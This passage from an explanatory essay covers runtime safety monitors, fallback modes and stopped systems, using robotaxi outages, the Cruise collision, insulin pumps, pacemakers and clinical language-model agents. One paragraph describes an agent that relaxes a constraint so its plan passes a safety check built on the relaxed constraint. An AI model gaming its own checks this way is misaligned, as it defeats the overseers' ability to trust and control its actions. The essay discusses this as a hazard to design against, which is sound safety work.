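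A limit can also apply to the probability of an event. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proposes a filter, built from logs of past behaviour, that keeps the chance of an unsafe outcome during a task below a chosen ceiling, whichever language model the agent uses. The paper is about irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment. Injecting a drug is also irreversible, but a hospital would need logs that covered the rare and dangerous cases.

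These methods catch more hazards, but they depend on more information being correct. The laboratory monitor needs an accurate record of what is in each bottle, so a wrong label would defeat it. A pump could compare the drug with the prescription, which would catch an agent that picked the wrong drug, but it would miss a doctor's error in the prescription itself. If the check needs another learned model to interpret a scene or a medical record, that model may make the same mistakes as the agent.

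### Keeping the limits independent

A limit doesn't protect anyone if the agent can change it. Zhang and colleagues describe how this could happen on a power grid. An agent finds that no schedule satisfies every constraint, so it relaxes one and submits the resulting schedule to a safety check. The schedule passes because the check now uses the relaxed constraint. They propose specifying in advance which constraints the agent may relax, and having an outside safety layer check the problem the agent has set as well as its solution.

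The safety layer also has to keep working when the agent's computer fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if the backup and the switching logic run correctly, and that the original design protected only against faults in the complex controller. *S3A* describes a version of Simplex that puts the backup and switching logic on a separate chip. A designer who puts every safeguard in shared software gives up that protection, as the maker of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine did when it removed the hardware interlocks used in earlier models.

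Running the monitor on separate hardware does not protect against false measurements. If a distance sensor reads 40 metres when the gap is 20, the braking rule lets the car continue. Designers can add checks for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range, but a wrong reading within that range passes both.

Auto GCAS switches off its automatic recovery when a subsystem it needs has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a faulty navigation system, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The protection therefore fails open, which is reasonable while an alert pilot is flying. A driverless car has no pilot, so if its monitor loses a sensor, the car needs a second sensor or has to stop.

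### How much usefulness the limits cost

Tight limits prevent useful actions as well as dangerous ones. A monitor always set for a slippery road would brake the car in the example at 45 metres instead of 26.25, more than a second earlier than a dry road requires. In traffic, the car might hardly move. Hobbs and colleagues note that a safe region calculated in advance for a complex system may be much smaller than the true one.

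Because of this problem, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

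One way to loosen the limits safely is to calculate them as the system runs. The monitor simulates what the backup would do from the current position under current conditions, instead of looking up a region that engineers calculated for the worst case. This takes more computing power, and the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the trade-off between computing power and excess caution as a central problem in designing the switching rule.

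The safety layer can also adjust a command instead of replacing it, acting as a filter that finds the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed. In the car, it might reduce the AI's acceleration slightly at 40 metres so that full braking isn't needed at 27 metres. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) cites work in which such filters let language-model agents complete their tasks as before, provided the filter's model of the physical system was accurate enough.

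A more capable backup controller would let the system recover from more states, but capable controllers are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the backup. The backup proposes a plan, and the monitor accepts it only if it is safe. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. This approach could partly answer the objection that a simple backup cannot get a car clear of a junction.

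Every such plan has to end in a state that the system can hold. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a fixed-wing aircraft circling and a spacecraft staying in a safe orbit, while a ground vehicle can stop in a safe location. The braking calculation shows that the car stops before the obstacle, but not that the stopping place is safe.

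## Is a stopped vehicle safe?

Stopping a vehicle removes the danger from its own motion, but other traffic can still hit it. Whether the stop is safe depends on what keeps that traffic away and for how long.

Railways come closest to making a stop safe anywhere on the network. Signals divide a conventional line into sections and normally admit one train to each. On many lines, a stopped train's wheels complete an electrical circuit between the rails, which keeps the signal behind it at stop, so the next driver doesn't have to see the train. This protection lasts as long as the train stays there, but on a hot day without power or air conditioning, some passengers may force the doors and climb down onto the track. Stopping can also be unsafe during a fire in a long tunnel, so drivers there generally try to reach a station or the open air first.

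Only a painted line separates a car on a hard shoulder from the traffic. Its occupants can usually get out on the side away from the traffic and stand behind a barrier, so they may be fairly safe even if a lorry drifts into the car.

A vehicle stopped in a live lane is protected only by the attention of the drivers behind it. Suppose one of them is travelling at 80 km/h on an urban expressway, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². That driver needs about 75 metres to stop. If the car in front swerves and reveals a stationary taxi 40 metres ahead, the driver hits the taxi at about 73 km/h, because about 33 of the 40 metres are gone before the brakes come on.

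An airliner cannot stop until it is on the ground. It can circle while the crew deal with a problem, but only until its fuel runs out.

### The Wuhan outage

At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, people in the Chinese city of Wuhan began reporting driverless taxis that had stopped in the road. The police investigation found that more than 100 cars had halted, all from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reported that others were in the fast lane.

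The outcome for passengers depended largely on where their car had stopped. One car halted just after turning a corner. A message on its screen said that a fault in the driving system had caused the stop and that staff would arrive within about five minutes. According to the passenger's account, repeated in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), nobody had arrived after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached an agent within seconds and got out.

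Getting out was much harder on the fast roads. The doors opened, but a traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said some passengers hesitated to leave because of the traffic. A livestreamer who gave his name as Luka spent nearly two hours in a car on an expressway. Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reports that he made more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes before reaching customer service, which asked him to stay inside. He then called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could get out.

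Another passenger was stranded on an overpass for more than 90 minutes, surrounded by dump trucks. In Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026), the passenger describes calling repeatedly and being told each time that a specialist was on the way. The service cancelled the order after 10.30 p.m.

Lu Guanggu's trip on the elevated Third Ring Road should have taken 20 minutes but took almost two hours. About half an hour after his robotaxi stopped, an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that the car pulled off the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded. If so, the car could still move and did not need to wait in a traffic lane.

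Police reported no injuries, but Futurism's *Reality Brake Check*, citing an investigation by the magazine WIRED, counts at least three apparent crashes. In one, a driver hit a stationary Apollo Go car after the vehicle ahead of them suddenly changed lanes to avoid it, much as in the 40-metre example above.

The only official explanation published so far is the "system malfunction" in the police's preliminary assessment. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not. Apollo Go's cars rely on learned driving software, but no public finding shows that this software was at fault. The outage is therefore useful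 for studying the effects of stopping, but it provides little evidence about how learned systems fail.

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the day after the outage and returned to some outlying districts only in August. Chinese regulators stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze kept every company from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or expanding to another city. The Straits Times, also citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June.

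### How much harm stopped cars do

The absence of reported injuries in Wuhan is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each of 100 stops had independently carried a 3% chance of injuring someone, there would have been about a 5% chance that nobody got hurt. Three crashes among roughly 100 stopped cars is also a high rate for a measure meant to reduce risk. But 100 cars on one evening in one city are too few to give a reliable figure, and the crash count may well be incomplete because it comes from videos and social media posts.

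Stopped cars can also harm people who are nowhere near them, for example by delaying an ambulance. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 50 reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its crews. That count doesn't measure how long the crews were delayed or whether anyone was harmed as a result, so it is hard to compare the danger of stopping a faulty car with the danger of letting it continue.

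### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman by pulling out of traffic, which seems the obvious remedy for what happened in Wuhan.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A car with a human driver first hit the woman as she crossed the street and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a stop. Its software registered the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* (Gioino, 2026) gives the same distance.

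Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realized the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars because the software could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still.

Had the car stayed where it stopped, the woman would have been spared the injuries from the dragging, though not those from the two impacts. The software misclassified the collision, and the fallback acted on that error, with no broken wire or missing signal involved. This makes the Cruise case better evidence about learned driving systems than the Wuhan case, although the published account doesn't establish that a learned component made the mistake.

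Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that cars in a situation like Wuhan's should ideally be able to pull over to the roadside. That is sensible for a car that has hit nothing and can still detect the road. After an impact, though, the car may be unable to detect what is under or in front of it, and driving even a few metres slowly can be worse than blocking a city street for an hour.

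A designer could build this distinction into a simple rule. After any impact, the car stays still until a person has checked the scene, through its cameras or in person. If it has hit nothing, it leaves the lane. The software wouldn't have to work out what kind of collision had occurred, which Cruise's software got wrong. But a sensor would have to detect the impact, and light contact with a pedestrian may be hard to distinguish from a pothole. The rule would also hold a car in fast traffic after a harmless scrape, so on an expressway someone would have to check very quickly.

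### Should a pause in a live lane count?

These cases suggest that the standards are too lenient about stopping in the road. A minimal risk condition only has to reduce the risk, and almost any faulty car is less dangerous stopped than moving, so a manufacturer could claim that its car can always reach that condition just by braking.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition in SAE J3016 to include a minimum requirement. He wrote the piece after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's robotaxis standing in traffic, and he had already spent four years arguing for this change.

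Smith's argument depends on the difference between two of SAE's levels of automation. At level 3, the system drives but relies on a person who is ready to take over. At level 4, it has to manage without one. If a car waiting for help from a remote worker keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would call it level 4. If it just stops in a live lane where a human driver would have kept going, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. That label would be a problem for a driverless taxi company, because a level 3 system needs someone to take over and there is no one in the driver's seat.

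Manufacturers reasonably reply that stopping in the lane is sometimes the best option left. A car that has lost its steering can't get to the shoulder, some elevated roads have no shoulder, and a car that has just hit someone shouldn't try to reach one. If regulators treated every such stop as a failure, they would give designers a reason to keep cars moving when they are damaged or have misread their surroundings, which can cause serious injury, as the Cruise collision showed.

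Smith's comparison with a human driver resolves much of this. People also stop in a live lane when the engine dies and stay where they are after hitting a pedestrian, but they don't stop in the fast lane because they've lost phone signal. A minimum standard based on this comparison would allow a car to stay in the lane if it couldn't safely leave, but not if it could have driven off, as Lu's apparently could.

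The comparison is still difficult to apply, because someone has to establish afterwards what the car could have done, using records that the manufacturer holds. In Wuhan, the public doesn't know why the cars stopped. A regulator could also find that a stop was unavoidable at the time and still blame the design, for example if the car could have kept driving with one more sensor. And a new label wouldn't clear stopped cars from the road unless the law attached consequences to it.

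Chinese regulators are setting requirements for both the car and its operator. A mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. A draft from June required the car to cope by itself when its data link is unstable or remote help fails, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Shanghai's separate rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles require a minimal-risk response and require the operator to send staff to an immobilized vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models.

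Fifteen minutes is much better than two hours, but another driver could hit the stationary car well before then, and a traffic jam may delay staff on their way. The requirement on the car matters more because it could keep the car from waiting in a live lane.

### When the whole fleet stops

The Wuhan outage was also dangerous because so many cars stopped at once. A single broken-down taxi is routinely manageable because the other lanes keep moving, a recovery crew is free and someone answers the phone. A designer who judges a stop in the lane to be acceptable is relying on these conditions, usually without saying so.

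Many vehicles in a fleet can easily lose these conditions at once. Robotaxi companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on shared central systems, as Tech Brew points out, so one fault there can affect many cars. This is a common-cause failure like the ones that disable spare channels, but here the parts assumed to be independent are whole vehicles.

Suppose a company has ten recovery crews, and each crew needs 30 minutes to reach and clear a car. If one car fails, a crew clears it in half an hour. If 100 fail together, clearing them all takes five hours, even if traffic never delays the crews. Each car behaves the same way in both cases, so testing cars one at a time, however thoroughly, would not reveal the longer wait.

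Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others in pictures of the San Francisco jams. Freeing them may mean moving particular cars in a particular order. He thinks this could be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

A fleet can also stop without a failure in its central systems. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, a number of Waymo cars apparently ran out of battery in heavy traffic and stopped in the road, some of them in intersections full of pedestrians. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and local authorities, particularly the fire department, needed several hours to get them out. The article draws on news reports and social media, and the number of cars is unclear. If the account is right, waiting in the jam drained the cars' batteries, and each stopped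 car made the jam worse for the rest.

The fire crews' work also supports Smith's complaint that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidizing automated vehicles. He and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and recovery crews, and roads blocked by the vehicles. They want to involve local officials, who often know the most but have the least power. Tech Brew found no widely adopted plan of this kind in China or elsewhere.

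Some remedies are ordinary engineering. An operator can divide its fleet between separate servers, so one fault stops a tenth of the cars instead of all of them. It can also release new software to a few cars first, and send cars off the road while they still have enough charge to leave it. These measures keep the number of simultaneous stops closer to what crews and traffic can handle, but they don't make an individual stop safer.

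### What follows for lockouts, backups and outside limits

Stopping and locking makes most sense after a collision, when the car's record of events is least reliable and someone may be underneath it. On a fast road, a lockout fails the time-to-harm test, measured from when the vehicle stops, because a following driver can hit a stationary car within seconds, and help took up to two hours to arrive in Wuhan. A lockout could still be useful on such a road if it took effect only once the car had left the lane. The car would then wait on the shoulder until a person reset it, as a burner does after a lockout.

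That last stretch of driving is the best argument for fail-operational design in cars. To complete it, a car may need only steering, brakes, some view of the road and enough charge for a few hundred metres, all without a network connection. The Wuhan incident strengthens the case for these, but the Cruise incident shows that even a short, slow fallback manoeuvre can cause serious injury if the car has misunderstood its situation. A second steering channel or a separate backup computer wouldn't have helped the woman in San Francisco unless it also had a way to detect her.

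A limit outside the AI might have helped her. A simple circuit could block the motor after any impact until a person had checked, however the driving software classified the collision. The same kind of limit would not have helped in Wuhan, where the danger came from cars that did not move. A monitor like the one in the braking example would have classified them all as safe, because their speed was zero. Its designer would have to include the car's location in the definition of a safe state. The monitor would then have to detect which lane the car is in and whether the next one is clear, which requires much of the complicated perception that an outside limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

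## Is a patient safe when automated treatment stops?

When automated treatment stops, the patient is in danger from the illness it was controlling. Moving the patient doesn't help, as it would for a stopped car, which is in danger mainly from other traffic. How long the patient stays safe depends on how badly they need the treatment and how long its effects last after it stops.

The patient's safety also depends on which part of the equipment has stopped. Many automated devices have a controller that decides how much treatment to give and a separate pump or ventilator that delivers it. If only the controller stops, treatment can continue at a fixed setting. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) explains that a ventilator on fixed settings with no clinician present is an open loop. It can't respond if the patient gets worse, but it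 still moves air, and the patient may be fine for hours. If the ventilator itself stops, a patient who can't breathe alone needs help within minutes.

### From seconds to weeks

The times below are rough clinical figures for someone who depends completely on a treatment that suddenly stops. They vary a great deal between patients.

| Treatment that stops | First serious harm | Rough time to harm |
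|---|---|---|
| Pacing, for a heart that barely beats without it | Fainting, then death | Seconds to minutes |
| Ventilation | Brain damage | A few minutes |
| A drug that keeps up blood pressure | Organs short of blood | Minutes |
| An anaesthetic infusion during surgery | Waking during the operation | Several minutes |
| Insulin from a pump, in type 1 diabetes | Ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | Several hours |
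| A repeat prescription | Relapse or withdrawal | Days to weeks, sometimes less |

Staff are usually closest to the patients who would be harmed soonest if treatment stopped. An anaesthetist stays with the patient during surgery and an intensive care nurse is a few steps away, whereas someone with an insulin pump may be asleep at home. Pacemakers are the exception, because a patient whose pacing stops in a supermarket can faint within seconds. The device therefore needs a built-in fallback.

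A patient may not recover quickly even with staff nearby. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reviews automatic control of vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. Clinicians adjusting these drugs by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. A change in the flow of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, then takes another three to five minutes to work. The patient's pressure may therefore stay low for five to seven minutes or longer, even in a staffed operating theatre. A quick injection of phenylephrine, another vasopressor, works faster but still takes one to three minutes.

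Those response times come from ordinary manual care. A loud alarm might bring someone faster, but staff who have stopped watching because the treatment is automated might take longer to work out what is wrong.

### What a device does when its automation stops

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) takes its definition of *fallback mode* from IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment to match. A device enters this mode when it stops operating because it has detected a fault, so an undetected fault doesn't trigger fallback.

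One option is to hold the last rate. This suits a patient whose needs change slowly, but it can also preserve a mistake. Suppose a blood-pressure sensor slips and reads too low for two minutes before the device detects the fault. The controller will have raised the dose by then, and holding the rate keeps the patient on the higher dose.

A device can instead return to a rate that a clinician chose in advance. A slipped sensor can't distort that rate, but it may be out of date. FDA warns that a controller can keep a vital sign steady while the patient deteriorates, so no alarm sounds. For example, a patient who is bleeding internally may have a normal blood pressure only because the pump has tripled the dose. If the device then drops to the rate that suited the patient two hours ago, the pressure may collapse, so holding the last rate would be safer for this patient.

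Stopping a drug and sounding an alarm makes sense when too much of the drug is more dangerous than too little. An opioid overdose, for example, can stop a patient's breathing, while a missed dose mostly causes pain.

The safest fallback differs between patients and places of care, so FDA doesn't prescribe one for every device. In its example, when a sensor disconnects, the device notifies the user and continues to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. The screen should show how much of the drug the patient has had, recent vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. FDA also recommends that makers allow for the user's reaction time and verify that real users can do what the fallback requires.

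Restarting automated treatment is also risky, because the device may not count doses given by hand while it was off. Suppose a pump limited to 6 milligrams of sedative an hour delivers 3 milligrams before its sensor fails, and a nurse then gives 2 by hand. If the pump restarts within the hour and counts only its own doses, it may deliver another 3, for a total of 8. To prevent this, the FDA recommends that, before automatic mode resumes, the device prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave.

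The guidance isn't binding and makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. Makers of controllers that use it should describe how they trained the model and discuss their test plans with the agency. The fallbacks don't need to change, because a pump can hold a fixed rate whatever kind of software was adjusting it.

### An hour without insulin and a night without it

Stopping insulin delivery can be safe at first and become dangerous later. Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes goes to bed with a glucose level of 5 mmol/L (90 mg/dL). If her pump keeps delivering insulin, her glucose will fall to 3.5 within an hour and stay there. Anything below about 4 is low, and a severe low can cause a seizure. The pump predicts the fall and suspends her insulin.

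The insulin already under her skin keeps working for a while. Assume that its effect halves every hour, and that with no insulin at all her glucose would rise by 3 mmol/L an hour. After *t* hours, the suspension has raised her glucose above what it would otherwise have been by:

3 × [*t* − (1 − 0.5^*t*) ÷ 0.693] mmol/L

| Time suspended | Insulin effect remaining | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 4.3 mmol/L |
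| 2 hours | 25% | 6.3 mmol/L |
| 4 hours | 6% | 11.4 mmol/L |
| 8 hours | Under 1% | 23.2 mmol/L |

After an hour, the suspension has prevented the low, and after two hours she no longer needs it. By morning, she has had almost no working insulin for several hours, and her body has started to burn fat and produce the acids that cause ketoacidosis. The numbers are illustrative, and real glucose levels don't follow such a smooth curve, but the sequence is realistic.

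If an insulin pump stops while a patient is asleep, a working controller would restart it when her glucose rose, provided the sensor was reading correctly, whereas a lockout would keep it off until she woke up and pressed a button. This pump can safely stay off for perhaps two hours, so the design needs a timer that returns it to a preset rate if nobody responds.

A safety system outside the controller needs the same timer. Martin, of Lloyd's of London, models an artificial pancreas in which an AI controller learns to manage a patient's glucose and a separate safety system monitors the controller. If such a safety system can suspend insulin but can't restart it, it protects the patient from an overdose but puts them at risk of getting too little insulin.

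### The insulin pumps that lost power

In early 2024, a phone app caused some people's insulin pumps to shut down, sometimes overnight. The pump, Tandem's t:slim X2, adjusts insulin automatically from glucose readings. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024), a new version of the pump's iPhone app could repeatedly crash and relaunch automatically. Each cycle increased Bluetooth traffic with the pump, which could drain its battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

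The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app. By 15 April 2024, there had been 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths. In August, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalizations, and no deaths. The company counted only confirmed high blood sugar or events that needed medical intervention, which may explain much of the difference.

Tandem released a corrected app in March, but some pumps continued to run down, and the company released another version on 20 August. In the meantime, it told users to charge the pump before sleeping and to carry backup supplies.

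The fault was in an app, and neither notice attributes it to the dosing algorithm, so the case is not evidence of how well AI doses insulin. It is more useful as an example of a fallback that was not independent of the system it backed up. Returning to a preset rate is a reasonable response to a lost glucose reading, but the pump needs power to do it. Here, an app that people used largely to view information drained the one battery that powered automatic dosing, fixed-rate dosing and the pump's own alarms. An AI agent that polls a device too often could also drain its battery, without ever sending it a wrong dose.

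No deaths were reported, which fits how slowly harm develops when an insulin pump stops. Low-battery alerts gave many users a chance to recharge, and those whose pumps stopped usually had hours to notice and inject insulin. If the same fault had stopped a pump delivering norepinephrine, the patient would have had only minutes.

### The pacemakers that could not leave safety mode

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers had a fallback that kept working, as advocates of fail-operational design recommend. It still harmed some patients because it was poorly suited to them and nobody could switch it off.

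Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) explains that a manufacturing problem could raise a pacemaker battery's internal resistance as the battery aged. The voltage then dipped when the pacemaker needed more power, usually to communicate with equipment outside the body. If the voltage fell too far, the pacemaker reset itself. Three resets within 48 hours put it permanently into Safety Mode.

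A householder can reset a locked-out gas burner with a button, but a pacemaker in Safety Mode needs replacing, which means surgery.

Safety Mode paces the heart at a fixed 72.5 beats a minute, and doctors can't adjust any of its settings. It is also more likely to register electrical signals from nearby muscles as heartbeats and withhold a pulse the heart needs. Patients whose hearts beat adequately on their own may hardly notice, but those who depend on every pulse may faint or die.

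Safety Mode also used more power than some patients' normal settings, even though a weak battery had triggered it. A pacemaker normally keeps enough charge for three months after it signals that it needs replacing. Boston Scientific warned that a device in Safety Mode might not last that long.

In December 2024, the company reported 697 confirmed malfunctions among about 203,000 affected devices, roughly one in 290. About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode happened during clinic checks, where staff could respond. The rest happened during patients' daily lives, and two patients who depended on their pacemakers had died.

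The reported harm has since grown. HealthDay's *Boston Scientific Recalls Accolade Pacemaker Devices* reported 832 injuries and two deaths. By 18 March 2026, according to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem. The company's original notice described early replacement as the most common outcome, so many of those injuries may be the replacement operations. The counts also don't measure the failure rate, because the company has widened the recall and more people know to report problems.

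Clinics had trouble finding out which patients were affected. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific and Potential Need for Early Device* (2024) warned that Safety Mode can be detected only at an office visit or through remote monitoring. But communication with outside equipment most often caused the voltage to dip, so a routine check for Safety Mode could trigger it.

In August 2025, Boston Scientific released software that switched off wireless communication in pacemakers with failing batteries. The software didn't always switch the wireless link off completely, and a nearby magnet could make it misread a battery test and disable the link unnecessarily. A second update in March 2026 corrected both problems. If a pacemaker disables the link because of its battery, a remotely monitored patient now appears on the clinic's "not monitored" list after 14 days.

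This case did not involve learned software either. It matters for AI because engineers usually design a fallback for an average patient and expect it to run briefly. When an AI has been adjusting treatment closely to each person, switching to the fallback is a bigger change for the patients whose needs are most unusual. Before choosing one fixed setting for everyone, a designer would have to ask how well, and for how long, the most dependent patient would manage on it.

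### When a blood-pressure controller loses its signal

Vasopressor systems, unlike the pacemakers, may use their fallbacks often. Felippe and colleagues describe an early study in which staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mainly because shivering disturbed the blood-pressure cuff.

Some sensors are also more likely to fail in the sickest patients. A finger cuff estimates blood pressure from circulation in the finger, and poor circulation weakens its signal. Very ill patients often have poor circulation in their hands, and vasopressors can reduce it further by narrowing blood vessels. A line inside an artery is more reliable, but it isn't justified for every patient.

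When readings stop, a controller may reuse the last one. Felippe and colleagues consider this acceptable for very short gaps but hazardous for long ones. Suppose the target pressure is 65 and the last reading before the signal failed was 55. The patient recovers to 70, but the controller still has 55 as its input and keeps raising the dose. Many controllers also add up past errors, so after five minutes this one has accumulated a large false shortfall. When the signal returns, the controller may keep giving too much until that total comes back down.

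If the controller holds the last reading, it can therefore keep raising the dose without a valid measurement. Holding the last dose prevents this, though that dose may become wrong as the patient changes.

A failed connection can create a similar problem without any decision by the designer, because the pump may keep following an outdated command after it loses contact with the controller. A regular "still connected" signal lets the pump detect the lost connection and switch to a deliberately chosen fallback.

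More sophisticated control doesn't necessarily help. One system for obstetric patients gave drugs according to blood pressure and heart rate. Its successor, which also reacted to how fast the pressure was changing, performed worse, with a typical error of 13.1% compared with 9.5%. Felippe and colleagues suggest that it overreacted to noisy measurements. Engineers wrote the rules and formulas for these systems, but a learned controller that reacts to fine detail in a noisy signal could easily overreact too.

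Patients lose the benefit of automatic control when it stops, even if the handover goes smoothly. In studies of major surgery and critical care, the reported figures for low blood pressure were below 2% with automatic control and between 12% and 26% with manual control. Most of these patients had a reliable arterial line, so the results may not apply to wards with simpler sensors. Still, a design that hands control back at every minor disturbance loses much of that benefit.

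### Handing the patient back to staff

Researchers in the SAM project studied how hospitals could make AI-controlled drug infusion safe in intensive care. According to the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)*, they focused on the whole clinical system rather than the pump alone. They used four scenarios with different levels of automation to learn how people viewed the risks, the handover and the investigation of accidents.

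University of York's *Handling change during operation* sets out what a hospital should define before it lets an AI control an infusion:

- **Limits.** The AI may cross a soft limit, but doing so signals that a handover is coming. It must never exceed a hard limit.
- **Transfer state.** While staff are taking over, the AI can keep adjusting the dose, hold it steady or return to the last output known to be safe. The hospital has to decide how long this state may last.
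- **Safe state.** Once staff have control, the AI can switch off or stay in "hot standby", ready to take over again.
- **Re-engagement.** Staff need criteria and a process for giving control back to the AI.
- **Records.** A log should help staff grasp the patient's situation quickly and act on it.

The time limit on the transfer state is probably the most useful item, because whoever sets it has to consider how long the patient can tolerate that state. Two hours might be reasonable for suspended insulin, but the limit for norepinephrine at a fixed rate may be only a few minutes, depending on how unstable the patient is.

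The guidance doesn't supply these values, and a hospital could fill in every item and still choose poor ones. It therefore recommends rehearsing the procedure in simulation and on the ward to check that staff can follow it. A rehearsal might show, for example, that a log takes five minutes to read when a nurse has only two.

Handover is easiest when an expert is already at the bedside. Tom Lawton, an intensive care consultant in Bradford, regularly tries an automated system that weans patients off ventilators. In the University of York's *Who decides when AI is safe enough?*, he says he has never left it running for more than four hours, because it eventually does something he can't make sense of and he turns it off. That is about as safe as a stop can be, because he chooses the moment and knows the patient. Those advantages are missing when the system stops automatically at 4 a.m. and one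 nurse is covering several beds.

### When a language model passes the case on

A language-model agent in a clinic usually stops by refusing a request or escalating it to a person. Both responses are fail-closed, but whether they are also fail-safe depends on what happens to the patient while the request waits.

Prescription renewal is a useful test because a delay seems harmless. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews some routine prescriptions for people with long-term conditions and refers cases it can't settle to a clinician. Most patients who request a renewal still have tablets left, so a delay would take much longer to harm them than a stopped pump would.

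A patient can still run out of tablets after the agent escalates a renewal request to a clinician. Suppose the clinician takes two working days, the pharmacy takes one and a three-day holiday weekend falls in between. A patient who asked with seven days of tablets left gets the new ones with a day to spare, but one who asked with three days left runs out. For many drugs a short gap does little harm, but missing a few doses of an epilepsy drug can lead to a seizure.

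An escalation rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. A system that escalates 10% of requests to a clinician who answers within hours may be safer than one that escalates 2% to an inbox nobody checks. Judging Utah's trial on this point would require data on how often the software escalated, how long escalated patients waited, and how many of them missed doses.

A reasonable reduced mode would be a short bridging supply, such as a week's tablets, which the agent could authorize while a clinician reviews the request. But if the agent escalated because the drug might be harming the patient, more tablets could prolong the harm, so the fallback has to depend on why the agent stopped.

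Refusal becomes more dangerous when an agent controls equipment. If an agent refuses to continue halfway through adjusting an infusion, the pump keeps running at the last rate the agent set, possibly without an alarm, though the agent's developer may think of the refusal as a safe stop.

### Locking the controller while treatment continues

The medical evidence counts against designs that stop treatment and wait for a person, except where an overdose is the greater danger. Patients who depend on pacing or ventilation can't safely go without it while they wait. They can go without blood-pressure drugs for a few minutes at most, and even insulin can't safely be stopped for a whole night.

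A lockout makes much more sense if it applies only to the AI controller. The controller stays disconnected until a clinician re-engages it, as in a latched Simplex design, while the pump keeps delivering at a fixed rate. This gives staff time to check the patient, but the fixed rate will eventually become unsuitable as the patient's condition changes.

That arrangement is already fail-operational, so this evidence is a stronger argument for keeping essential functions running than the evidence from stopped cars. But the pacemakers show that a reduced mode can kill when it lasts too long or doesn't suit the patient, and the insulin pumps show that it needs its own power. A designer who promises continued treatment has to show that the reduced mode will run and that the most dependent patients can survive on it until help arrives.

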